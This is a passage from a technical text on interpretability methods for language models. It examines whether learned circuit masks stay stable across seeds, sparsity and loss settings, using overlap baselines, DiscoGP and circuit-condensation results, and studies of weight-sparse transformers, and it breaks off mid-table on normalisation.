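Components that many tasks need can make the top two rows hard to tell apart, so the random sets and other tasks' circuits from the necessity test are useful here too. Training a second mask on questions and testing it on statements also helps. If each mask fails on the other kind of prompt, and removing the components it selects harms only its own kind, the model probably has two mechanisms, as in the two-rule task. If the new mask works on both kinds, the old one was probably too narrow.

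Masks also need careful testing on prompts the model gets wrong, because the model might produce wrong answers through a different mechanism from right ones. In the IOI errors that Zhang and colleagues traced, the mechanism was mostly the same. The S-inhibition heads and name movers that usually find the right name also produced the wrong one once they received the missing inputs. A correct account of those heads should therefore cover both outcomes, and a mask that reproduces only the right answers leaves out part of the mechanism.

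## Repeating the search with other seeds and sparsity settings

Ablation, patching and new prompts all test an already trained mask. An experimenter can also retrain the mask from another random start, or with another size target, and check whether the search keeps the same components. Two trained masks almost never match exactly, and even random masks share some components, so the experimenter has to compare the overlap between trained masks with the overlap between random ones.

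### What differs between runs

Edge Pruning and DiscoGP both start the trainable number behind each switch at a random value and add fresh noise to every switch at every training step. A seed fixes these draws, and usually the order of the training prompts too. Small differences in these draws can have lasting effects. For example, if two heads do the same job and the noise happens to favour one early on, the size penalty will tend to remove the other.

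Methods without such noise can also return different circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output but tests the heads within a layer in an arbitrary order. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues changed only that order and kept the same threshold. The resulting IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run. Chen and colleagues also got different circuits from attribution patching when they changed only the names in the prompts.

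Fixing the seed doesn't remove all variation. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, repeated 23 searches with identical settings and seeds. Most gave the same number of edges, but one circuit went from 18 edges to 67.

### Overlap and its baseline

Suppose two masks keep sets $A$ and $B$ out of $N$ components. Three quantities help to compare them:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{containment} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}, \qquad \text{expected overlap} = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{N}$$

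The last is the number of components that two random sets of the same sizes would share on average.

IoU is low when circuits differ greatly in size. Senthil Kumar's IOI searches on Llama-3.2-3B returned circuits with 8 to 267 edges, depending on the seed. Even if the smallest lies entirely inside the largest, their IoU is only 0.03, while their containment is 1. Containment can be misleadingly high, because a mask that keeps almost every edge contains nearly any other mask.

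The IoU expected by chance depends heavily on how much the masks keep. If each mask keeps a fraction $p$ of the components, it is about $p/(2-p)$. For masks that keep 3% of the edges, this is 1.5%. Haider and colleagues' node mask for IOI keeps 34 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Two random masks of that size would share about 8 heads on average, which gives an IoU of 13%.

Raw IoU figures can be misleading because some overlap is expected by chance. One pair of Chen and colleagues' circuits has an IoU of 64.2% when compared by nodes, but the circuits include 68% and 73% of the nodes, so chance alone would give 54%. The 64.2% is therefore weak evidence of agreement. When compared by edges, the same circuits have an IoU of 4.1%, about twice the 1.9% expected by chance.

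Learned masks can also easily overlap more than random sets do, because a working mask needs edges that connect the input to the output, and many tasks use the same early MLP blocks. Masks trained by the same method for a different task would be a stricter control. If two IOI masks overlap no more than an IOI mask and a docstring mask do, the overlap probably comes from general language processing or from the search method.

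### A penalty for repeating an earlier circuit

Chen and colleagues argue against the assumption that each ability of a language model has a unique or nearly unique mechanism. They looked for alternatives with DiscoGP, masking edges only and setting discarded edges to zero. After finding one circuit, with edges $R$, they searched again with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DiscoGP}} + \frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

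Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DiscoGP}}$ is the usual loss, $\lambda_o$ sets the weight of the new term, $E$ is the set of all edges, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is close to 1 when edge $e$ is on. Every edge reused from the earlier circuit therefore adds to the loss, which pushes the search toward another way to do the task.

On IOI, this produced circuit A, with 1,158 edges, and circuit B, with 1,289. Both choose the right name on every prompt, but they share only 96 edges. On the docstring task and seven tests of grammatical agreement, the pairs had IoUs between 5.1% and 11.0%. All these circuits were more than 91% accurate, although on each grammar test the second circuit was 0.7 to 6.7 percentage points less accurate than the first.

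Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap on IOI as close to chance. With about 32,500 edges in the model, random circuits of these sizes would share 46 edges, give or take about 7. The actual overlap is twice that, even though the penalty discouraged it. Their other runs allow the same calculation for circuits that differ only in their seeds:

| Pair of IOI circuits | Edges shared | Expected by chance | IoU | Containment |
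|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two runs, different seeds only | 292 | 27 | 18.5% | 33% |
| First two runs of a series with the penalty | 213 | 27 | 12.9% | 23% |
| Circuits A and B | 96 | 46 | 4.1% | 8% |

Without the penalty, the circuits found with two different seeds share eleven times as many edges as they would by chance. They still differ on two thirds of their edges, so neither circuit can be the only one that works.

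A removal test counts against the stronger claim that circuits like A and B are separate mechanisms, both active in the intact model. When Chen and colleagues removed A's edges from the intact model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained. If B were an independent mechanism, it should have kept working, as the remaining circuit does in Wang and colleagues' example of two identical circuits.

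Either the 96 shared edges are crucial to both circuits, or the rest of the network interferes with B once A is gone. Restoring only the shared edges to the damaged model would help distinguish these explanations. A second experiment favours the first explanation.

### What twenty runs have in common

Chen and colleagues repeated each search 20 times, with and without the penalty. The table compares the IOI results with those expected from 20 random circuits of the same average size as the unpenalised ones.

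| | Seeds only | With penalty | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size | 987 | 929 | 987 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% | – |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 | about $10^{-26}$ |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 | about 15,000 |
| Average number of circuits containing each of those edges | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The other tasks gave similar results, with 9 to 50 edges common to all 20 circuits. Pythia-160M also gave similar results, although its IOI circuits were more than twice as large and only about 80% accurate.

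Chen and colleagues divide the number of edges in all 20 circuits by the number in at least one. On IOI this gives 0.30% without the penalty and 0.15% with it, and they conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core. But this ratio can't rise as runs are added, because a new circuit can remove edges from the intersection but can't add any. If a model had a core of 200 edges and each search found a random 90% of them, only about 24 would appear in all 20 runs.

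The rate at which the intersection shrinks is more informative. Without the penalty, it contained 292 edges after two runs, 128 after three, 32 after ten and 20 after twenty. If every run had found the same 292 edges, the count would not have fallen. If all the surviving edges had been equally replaceable, the count would have kept falling at its initial rate, leaving less than one edge after ten runs. Instead, a small group of edges kept recurring, while most appeared in only some of the runs.

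With the penalty, the 11 edges common to all 20 circuits achieve more than 90% accuracy with everything else set to zero. The remaining 900 or so edges in a typical circuit add less than ten percentage points. IoU counts every edge equally, so it mostly measures whether the searches agree on edges that make little difference. For IOI, the searches did converge on a core, and A and B plausibly depend on it too.

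### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues tried every subset of the 11 edges and found three that choose the right name 86.7% of the time. They form a single chain:

1. from the input to MLP 0, the MLP block in the first layer
2. from MLP 0 to the value input of head 10.7
3. from head 10.7 to the output

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which means it lowers the right name's score in the intact model, so it's strange to find it at the centre of a circuit that gets the answer right.

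The wiring may explain this. The chain supplies the head's value input but not its query or key inputs, which determine where it attends. With those inputs at zero, the head cannot distinguish between positions, so it should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. It would then lower a name's score once for each time the name occurs. In "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", it would lower the score for "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead.

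This explanation is an inference from the edges, and the head's attention pattern in the pruned model could confirm or refute it. If it's right, all 20 searches found an artefact of zero ablation. The circuit would get the right answer by counting names, using a head that pushes against the right answer in the intact model. More seeds couldn't have exposed the problem, because those searches would have used zero ablation too.

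#### Are the three edges indispensable?

When Chen and colleagues removed the three edges from the circuits found earlier, the circuits' average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they forbade DiscoGP from using the edges, it never found an IOI circuit that was more than 80% accurate. So far the edges look essential, at least to circuits that have to work with everything outside them set to zero.

Chen and colleagues then divided the prompts by whether the indirect object or the subject comes first and searched each half separately. This time, searches without the three edges found accurate circuits that kept less than 3.5% of the model. They conclude that the edges seem indispensable only because IOI combines two kinds of prompt.

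But dividing the prompts makes the task easier. If the indirect object is always in the same position, a circuit can simply output the name in that position. Mixing the two orders rules out this shortcut. To show that the edges are replaceable, a search would have to find a circuit that handles both orders without them, and none did. Testing each half's circuits on the other half would show whether they used the shortcut.

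Chen and colleagues also removed the edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They take the second row to mean that no single edge is indispensable. The third row is hard to understand. Breaking one link in a chain already stops the signal, so breaking another should change little. The edges do have other effects, since MLP 0 feeds many components and head 10.7 also sends its output to later layers. But removing the link from head 10.7 to the output leaves accuracy at 99.8%. Once that link is gone, removing the one from MLP 0 to the same head can only matter through the few components after the head, yet accuracy falls by 68 points. It's also odd that three different pairs of removals give almost identical results, all well below the 50% expected from guessing.

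Chen and colleagues don't explain the pattern. It might reflect an unusual interaction between the edges or a fault in the evaluation code, and someone should replicate it independently before anyone builds on it. If the pattern is real, it could help explain why the searches agree. DiscoGP's loss rewards a circuit whose removal breaks the model, and a circuit would earn that reward by keeping just two of these edges.

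### How far counting arguments go

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. They assume that each kept edge $e$ adds a fixed contribution $J_e(x)$ to the output on prompt $x$, so that a circuit's output is a reference value plus a sum:

$$z_C(x) \approx z_0(x) + \sum_{e \in C} J_e(x)$$

Different sets of edges can add the same total to the margin. For example, two edges that add 1 and 2 can replace one that adds 3. With enough possible circuits, some must give nearly the same outputs.

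To make this precise, they divide the possible outputs into small cells of width $\delta$. If no edge contributes more than $B$ in either direction and a circuit has $s$ edges, the number of cells is at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D$$

where $D$ is the number of output values to match, across all prompts. There are $\binom{|E|}{s}$ circuits of size $s$. If that is more than $K$, at least two circuits must land in the same cell. If it exceeds $K$ by a large enough factor, two circuits in the same cell must also have little overlap.

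Whether the condition holds depends on $D$, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values to match. If the only value for each prompt is the margin between the names, and it can fall in about 1,000 cells, matching it takes 10 bits per prompt. A choice of 1,158 edges from 32,500 takes about 7,200 bits to specify, so the guarantee holds for up to around 720 prompts. The proof uses a simpler graph with one switch for each head and MLP block. GPT-2 small has 156 of these switches, so the guarantee then holds for only 15 prompts. If a circuit has to match the scores of all 50,257 tokens, the guarantee fails on the first prompt.

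Many similar circuits may exist even without a guarantee, because real outputs aren't spread evenly over the cells. But two circuits in the same cell produce similar outputs that may still differ from the model's. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the pruned outputs stay near the intact model's. Their main theorem also assumes that a matching pair with low overlap exists. So their argument explains how different circuits could produce the same behaviour, but evidence that they do so in GPT-2 has to come from the experiments.

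### Stability depends on the loss

The seed matters much less for some objectives than for others. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with its usual KL loss and with a task loss.

| Loss | Average size | Accuracy | Lowest IoU between two runs | IoU expected by chance | Edges in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 320 | 98.7% | 0.064 | 0.005 | 35 |
| KL | 499 | 97.0% | 0.340 | 0.008 | 226 |

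On the docstring task, the lowest IoUs were 0.109 with the task loss and 0.344 with the KL loss. The least similar pair of IOI circuits trained with the task loss overlapped about 13 times as much as expected by chance. With the KL loss, nearly half of an average circuit's edges appeared in every run.

Chen and colleagues are wary of the KL results, suggesting that the circuits only seem stable because matching predictions over the whole vocabulary makes the search keep edges that have nothing to do with choosing between the names. That may be part of the explanation, but a KL loss also leaves less freedom on the task itself, because a circuit has to reproduce how strongly the model prefers one name on each prompt. For instance, it can't drop the negative name movers, as a task loss encourages it to. Comparing KL masks for IOI with KL masks for other tasks would show how much of the overlap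 isn't specific to IOI.

Either way, the low overlap under a task loss is poor evidence that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for IOI. A task loss is low for any set of edges that gives the right answer, and there are probably more of those than sets that behave like the model.

### Circuits that mostly repeat

Senthil Kumar found much greater stability, but in models that he had altered. Circuit condensation trains a model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. It adds a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable weights on top of the frozen ones, and repeats the following steps:

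1. Rank the remaining edges by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.
2. Replace the lowest 30% with activations from corrupted prompts.
3. Train the adapter so that the reduced model's outputs match the original model's.
4. Keep the cut if task accuracy stays within 5 points of the full model's and the model's perplexity on general text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo it and try one half as large.

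He ran this with three seeds on four tasks and eight models, from GPT-2 small to models with 4 billion parameters. The table gives medians over pairs of seeds.

| Task | IoU | IoU relative to chance | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.83 | 243 times | 0.95 |
| Docstring | 0.76 | 45 times | 0.94 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.68 | 59 times | 0.89 |
| IOI | 0.53 | 205 times | 0.93 |

The gap between containment and IoU on IOI suggests that searches with different seeds find mostly the same important edges but stop pruning at different circuit sizes. For example, if a circuit of 100 edges shares 93 of them with a circuit of 169, containment is 0.93 and IoU is 0.53.

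However, runs with different seeds had much in common from the start. A new adapter has no effect on the model, so every run begins by ranking the same edges in the same network. This ranking strongly influences the result. When Senthil Kumar replaced it with a random order, the final circuits were typically 50 times as large.

Changing the procedure had a much greater effect than changing the seed. The comparison procedure trained switches and an adapter together, which is closer to ordinary mask training. On most combinations of task and model, none of the settings tried for it preserved both the task and general ability. Where one did, the circuit could be a very different size from the one condensation found. For IOI on GPT-2 small, joint training kept 5 edges and condensation kept 58, so their IoU can't exceed 0.09. For induction on Gemma-3-1B, joint training kept 213 edges and condensation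 kept 3. Since each procedure also changes the weights, both circuits could be accurate for their own altered models.

Senthil Kumar also replaced the heads feeding the output with others from the same layers, and 30 of 32 circuits then performed at or below chance. The finished circuits therefore depend on particular heads, but other heads might have worked too if the adapter had trained the network to work with them instead. He acknowledges that running three seeds tests whether a circuit is stable but not whether it is unique.

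*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a discovery method on many random subsamples of the data and keeps only components whose selection is provably unaffected by small changes to the data set. This helps protect against circuits that depend on a few unusual examples. But the method would also keep a component that every run selects because of the ablation or the loss, even if it isn't part of a real mechanism.

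### Changing the size of the mask

A size sweep trains masks with a range of sparsity targets or penalties. In Haider and colleagues' method, for example, a number $\lambda$ sets the balance between performance and size:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)(\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}) + \lambda \sum_i \mathcal{L}_0(m_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}$ is the KL divergence from the intact model, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ rewards a sufficient margin for the right answer, and $\mathcal{L}_0(m_i)$ is the probability that switch $m_i$ is on. The same $\lambda$ can give masks of different sizes on different tasks or with different seeds, so the experimenter should compare masks by the number of components they keep.

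The masks in a sweep are nested if every larger mask contains all the components of each smaller one. We would expect nesting if the search removes the least important parts of one mechanism first. If a smaller mask contains components that a larger one lacks, the search may have switched to a different solution.

This happens, for example, in a model with three components, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its margin for the right answer is 3 if $b$ and $c$ are both on, 2 if $a$ is on but $b$ and $c$ are not both on, and 0 otherwise. The table compares the best mask at each size with masks built by noising each component in the intact model and keeping the components with the largest effects.

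| Size | Best mask | Margin | Mask from ranking | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ | 2 | $b$ | 0 |
| 2 | $b, c$ | 3 | $b, c$ | 3 |
| 3 | $a, b, c$ | 3 | $a, b, c$ | 3 |

The best masks of sizes 1 and 2 have nothing in common. Component $a$ is a backup whose removal has no effect on the intact model, but a strong size penalty selects it because it works alone. The masks from the ranking are nested, and the smallest contains half of the real mechanism, but it's useless as a circuit. (The tie between $b$ and $c$ is broken alphabetically.)

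Masks taken from the top of a ranking are always nested, so their nestedness isn't evidence of a real mechanism. The same is true of condensation, where each cut starts from the previous circuit. Nestedness is informative only when the experimenter trained the masks separately. Even then, seeds add noise, so it helps to compare the containment between masks of different sizes with the containment between masks of the same size from two seeds.

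#### Scores averaged over sizes

Comparing methods at one size can give an arbitrary winner. For the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues therefore average over sizes. Let $C_k$ be a circuit with a proportion $k$ of the model's edges and $f(C_k)$ its normalised margin, where 1 matches the model. The two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

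A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, as is a lower circuit–model distance (CMD), which is 0 when the circuit matches the model perfectly at every circuit size. A circuit with a larger margin than the model's improves CPR but worsens CMD, so CMD is the better score for judging whether a circuit behaves like the model.

For the three-component example, joining the points by straight lines from an empty circuit gives:

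| Masks | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Best at each size | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| From the ranking | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The best masks rank first on both scores, although the smallest consists of a component that isn't necessary in the intact model. Averaging over sizes measures how well a method can compress the behaviour, not whether the circuits at different sizes describe the same mechanism.

The averages also give little weight to the circuit sizes that researchers study. Circuits with more than half of the model's edges contribute half of each score, while those with between 0.5% and 4% of the edges contribute only 3.5%. A method could go from useless to perfect in that smaller range and improve its CPR by only 0.035, so it's better to look at the full curve.

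#### Choosing a size

As masks shrink, faithfulness often stays level over a wide range of sizes and then falls sharply. Masks in the level range can contain many unneeded components. These differ between seeds, which lowers the IoU without implying a different mechanism. To check for unneeded edges, Senthil Kumar tested every subset of edges in each of 19 condensed circuits with up to 13 edges. Eleven circuits had no smaller subset that still met the accuracy requirement, but one had 12 edges when 3 were enough.

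Comparing seeds just above the sharp fall avoids much of this slack. But a failure at very small sizes may result from how the search reached those sizes. Senthil Kumar tried to reach the size of each condensed circuit in fewer cuts, with extra adapter training after each cut. For circuits of 16 edges or fewer, median accuracy was 96.5% with the original gradual procedure, 45.0% with five cuts and 2.6% with one. For circuits above 200 edges, five cuts did about as well as the gradual procedure. A mask trainer that reaches a high sparsity target too quickly could likewise miss a small circuit that exists.

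### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

Runs with different seeds can find the same circuit because only one mechanism exists, or because every run has the same bias. The three-edge circuit probably reflects such a bias, and condensation's shared ranking could produce another. Repeating the search with a different ablation or loss therefore uses computing time better than running a hundred more seeds with the same settings. If the search keeps finding the same components under zero, mean and resample ablation, an artefact of one ablation can't explain them.

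Disagreement is just as ambiguous. It may come from idle edges, from a loss that many circuits satisfy, or from real redundancy in the model. Two masks can also differ on paper but work in the same way, like Makou and colleagues' circuits for rare and common words, or do equally well in training but behave differently on new prompts, as happened in 100 seeded runs on a weight-sparse transformer. To find out whether two disagreeing masks, A and B, represent redundant mechanisms, the experimenter can remove each from the intact model, and then both together:

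| Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little effect | Little effect | Destroys the behaviour | A and B are redundant mechanisms |
| Destroys the behaviour | Little effect | Destroys the behaviour | The model relies on A, and B is a backup or was assembled by the search |
| Destroys the behaviour | Destroys the behaviour | Destroys the behaviour | Both contain something essential, perhaps in the components they share |
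| Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | The model has another route, or neither mask found the mechanism |

Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B fit the third row, since removing either one reduces accuracy to about 46%. But DiscoGP's loss includes a term that trains each circuit so that its removal breaks the model, which makes the pattern in the first row almost impossible to find, even in a model that has two mechanisms. Anyone looking for redundancy should therefore train the masks without that term and use removal only to test the resulting circuits.

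## A case examined twice: circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Researchers have applied only one or two of these tests to most learned masks, but more to masks on weight-sparse transformers, which were designed to be easy to interpret. In November 2025 a team at OpenAI published circuits small enough to draw in full, along with several checks on the intact models. In February 2026 a replication on other data found circuits that looked just as tidy but often worked differently from the model.

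### Models with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, a neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream, so even a mask that keeps only a few neurons leaves thousands of connections to explain. Leo Gao and colleagues changed the model as well as the search in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few channels. Training and running such a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability.

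These masks select smaller units than the masks on GPT-2's heads. A node is one neuron, one channel of a head's query, key or value, or one channel through which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron connected to one read channel and one write channel therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. They set each discarded node to its average activation over the pretraining data. Because the pruned models were often badly calibrated, they also fitted a scale and a shift to the output scores. They say it is unclear whether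 this is principled in general.

Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Learned masks gave much smaller circuits than a gradient-based ranking at every target loss.

### Two circuits small enough to read

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP block computes two signals from the opening quote. One marks that a quote is present, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the presence signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening quote. The head uses the type signal as its value, so it copies the quote type to the last token.

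The circuit for closing lists has to choose between "]" and "]]", depending on whether the list is nested. One value channel, $v$, is active at every open bracket. The head that reads it attends about equally to all $n$ tokens so far, so its output is an average:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

A later head treats a large $d$ as a sign of a nested list. This is a poor way to count because $d$ also depends on the text's length. The numbers below are made up, with $v=1$ at each open bracket and a threshold of 0.15.

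| Prompt | Open brackets | Tokens | $d$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | ]] (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tested for both predicted errors. Stray open brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with "]]", and very long nested lists made the unpruned model output "]". The error on long lists also varied with the size of $d$ inside the model.

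This is some of the best evidence for any learned mask. The search optimised nothing about long lists, and the intact model failed on them as the circuit implied, whereas a circuit that counted brackets properly would have implied success. The failure is slightly weaker evidence for this circuit because dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists, and small models may generally do so whatever their mechanism. The match with $d$ and the stray brackets are more specific to the averaging mechanism.

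### Checks inside the intact model

Gao and colleagues also removed the circuits from the intact models, and the loss on the tasks rose severely. This result is informative because an ordinary mask loss doesn't reward it. General damage is an unlikely explanation, since the circuits make up such a tiny fraction of the nodes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) supports this with a comparison from another sparse model. It reports that ablating 11 random neurons left the probability of the right word at 99.8% of its original value, while ablating 20-neuron circuits, chosen by beam search, cut it to a median of 12% across 16 prompts. For a few prompts, the model kept much of its prediction without the circuit, probably because it had another route to the same word.

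The OpenAI team then spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, removing idle nodes by hand and using manual activation patching to check their descriptions of what the nodes do. One claim about the string circuit was that the head's query carries no information and acts as a constant. This simplification holds well even outside the task. Fixing the query at a constant value across the whole pretraining distribution raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

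They also used a sparse model to steer an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model jointly with maps between the two models' activations. Then they shifted a channel in the sparse model that encodes the quote type from "double" towards "single". Mapping this shift into the dense model sharply raised the probability of a single quote. A similar edit worked less well in a second task.

The published bracket circuit differs slightly from the one the search returned. An attention layer after the averaging head writes nearly the same signal to the same channel, so the team removed that layer's contribution and scaled up the head's. To test whether the layer was redundant, they replaced its contribution to the channel with a linear function of the head's signal. The pretraining loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. The layer's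 effect on that channel is therefore mostly redundant.

### The argument for averages

Gao and colleagues measure their circuits against causal scrubbing, a strict standard with two requirements. Activations that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable, and setting a discarded node to any value it takes on ordinary text must not disrupt the circuit. Their circuits don't fully meet either requirement. Replacing a node's activation with its average tests only one value, and in early experiments they found the full second requirement much harder to satisfy.

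One argument for mean ablation in the work on weight-sparse transformers is that resampling activations from a partner prompt can miss part of a circuit, because it leaves in place whatever the two prompts share. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them never disturbs the nodes that copy the name, and the search can leave those nodes out. Replacing activations with their averages over the pretraining data removes the name.

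They also argue that unnatural activations affect a circuit only if it depends on the discarded nodes, and that they should then hurt performance much more often than help it. This is very plausible for an ablation chosen at random, but a mask search doesn't choose at random, so it may find the rare combinations that help. The removal test can't rule this out, because it shows that the kept nodes matter without showing whether the discarded nodes do too.

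### The replication

Jacob Drori examined the method in a LessWrong post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). Drori followed the original training and pruning procedures closely but changed the data, the tasks and the ablation.

| | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 in most experiments | 2 |
| Training text | Python code | SimpleStories, a set of simple stories |
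| Nonzero weights | As few as 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 64, 1 in 200 or 1 in 500 |
| Tasks | 20, in code | 3, in English |
| Discarded nodes | Set to their average | Set to zero |

One task is to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". Another is a simplified version of IOI, where "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" should be followed by "her". The third is to decide whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark.

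The main result mostly held up. On the pronoun and IOI tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. For example, a head in the IOI circuit attends mostly to the start of the prompt, picks up the gender of the first name, and lowers the score of the wrong pronoun.

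Drori switched to zero ablation early on because it usually gave much smaller circuits. He later doubted this choice because mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Masks on random vision networks had made Drori suspect that the search could find circuits that weren't there. To test this, he kept the pronoun prompts and replaced the right answers with absurd ones. The correct next word became "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when".

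The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet a mask with about 30 nodes brought the loss below 0.05, which Drori equates with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

The model already distinguishes male from female names, and the nonsense rule uses the same distinction, so the search only had to create the link from gender to the output words. That makes this a good test of whether the search can assemble a circuit from pretrained parts. The choice of nodes can also provide more than enough information to specify such a link. If a model has 20,000 nodes, choosing 30 of them can encode about 320 bits, while assigning one of two words to each of the ten names in the prompts takes only 10 bits.

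The size difference is somewhat reassuring, as Drori says, because it shows that the real task is easier for the search. But an experimenter who gets a 30-node circuit for a real task can't tell whether the search missed a 10-node mechanism, or whether those 30 nodes do the task only after pruning. Running a nonsense version of every task and comparing circuit sizes at the same loss would at least give a scale for judging the result.

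### Heads and nodes that change roles

In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. This head attends strongly from the last token to the name in the intact model, but in the pruned model it attends equally to every token because the mask kept none of its query or key channels.

The pruned head still works because its remaining value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the whole prompt contains little except the name's gender. In the intact model, the head's other value channels carry information about other words, so the head has to attend to the name. Someone who read only the circuit would miss that attention step. Chen and colleagues' three-edge IOI circuit probably has the same flaw, since it also keeps a head's value input without its query and key.

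Drori then compared single nodes in the two models.

| Node | Pruned model | Intact model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, first layer | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| IOI, attention output | At the last token, depends on the first name's gender | At the last token, doesn't depend on it |
| Questions, MLP output | Negative on questions, about zero elsewhere | At the last token, doesn't distinguish questions |

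The top row is the least worrying. If the node is near zero for the other gender in each model, then it is higher for male names than for female names in both, and pruning has only shifted its values. A later node that reads the difference would get the same information.

A shift can't explain the other two rows. The attention output node lowers the score of "him" when the first name is female, which is what the pruned model needs. In the intact model, the node's value at the last token is unrelated to the first name, so it can't have that role there. The question node has the same problem. These comparisons are direct evidence of assembled mechanisms, and anyone with a mask can easily repeat them by recording each kept component in both models. But they are only examples, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the kept nodes changes roles.

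### One hundred searches for the same circuit

For the IOI task, Drori trained masks only on prompts in which the two names have opposite genders. On these prompts, two rules give the same answers: "use the pronoun for the first name" and "use the pronoun that doesn't match the second name". They give different answers when both names have the same gender.

| Prompt | First name's pronoun | Opposite of the second name |
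|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | her |

The intact model, which was 3,072 channels wide, scored 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones. It must mostly use the first name, although the small drop suggests the second may have some influence.

Drori ran the search 100 times with different starting values and data orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits scored close to zero on same-gender prompts, which weren't used in training. Guessing would score about 0.5, so these circuits were consistently following a wrong rule that fit the training prompts as well as the right one.

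The training set made this error possible, and adding same-gender prompts would remove this ambiguity. The spread between seeds showed that the loss did not determine the choice of circuit, but identifying the wrong circuits also required the prompts and the intact model's score.

### The most important nodes

In a footnote, Drori describes ablating one node at a time in the intact model, ranking the nodes by how much the task loss rose, and checking how many of the top 20 each circuit contained. Every circuit he looked at scored poorly.

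Drori isn't convinced by his own measure, although by the reasoning for noising this result should count heavily against the masks. The missing nodes were often active on most tokens, with no pattern he could interpret, and he suspects that they keep later activations in their usual range, much like a constant bias.

Constant activations can't be the whole explanation. Replacing a constant node with its average changes nothing, so the node would never rank as important under mean ablation, yet Drori saw the nodes in question under both mean and zero ablation. Their activations must vary in ways that matter to the intact model, though they may have little to do with the task. Swapping their values between prompts with different answers could test this. If the model's answer never changes to match the swapped values, the nodes don't carry the answer, and it would be reasonable to leave them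 out of a circuit for choosing the pronoun.

### How normalisation amplifies what is left

Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer and again before the output. Roughly, normalisation divides the stream by its length, so a shorter stream is scaled up more. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the stream, and Drori found that the stream before the last normalisation was smaller in the pruned model.

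Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours the right word, and everything else in the stream adds 20 at right angles to that direction. A mask then keeps only one of the ten nodes, and the contribution from the rest of the stream shrinks from 20 to 1.

| | Towards the right word | Everything else | Length | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10 | 20 | 22.4 | 0.45 |
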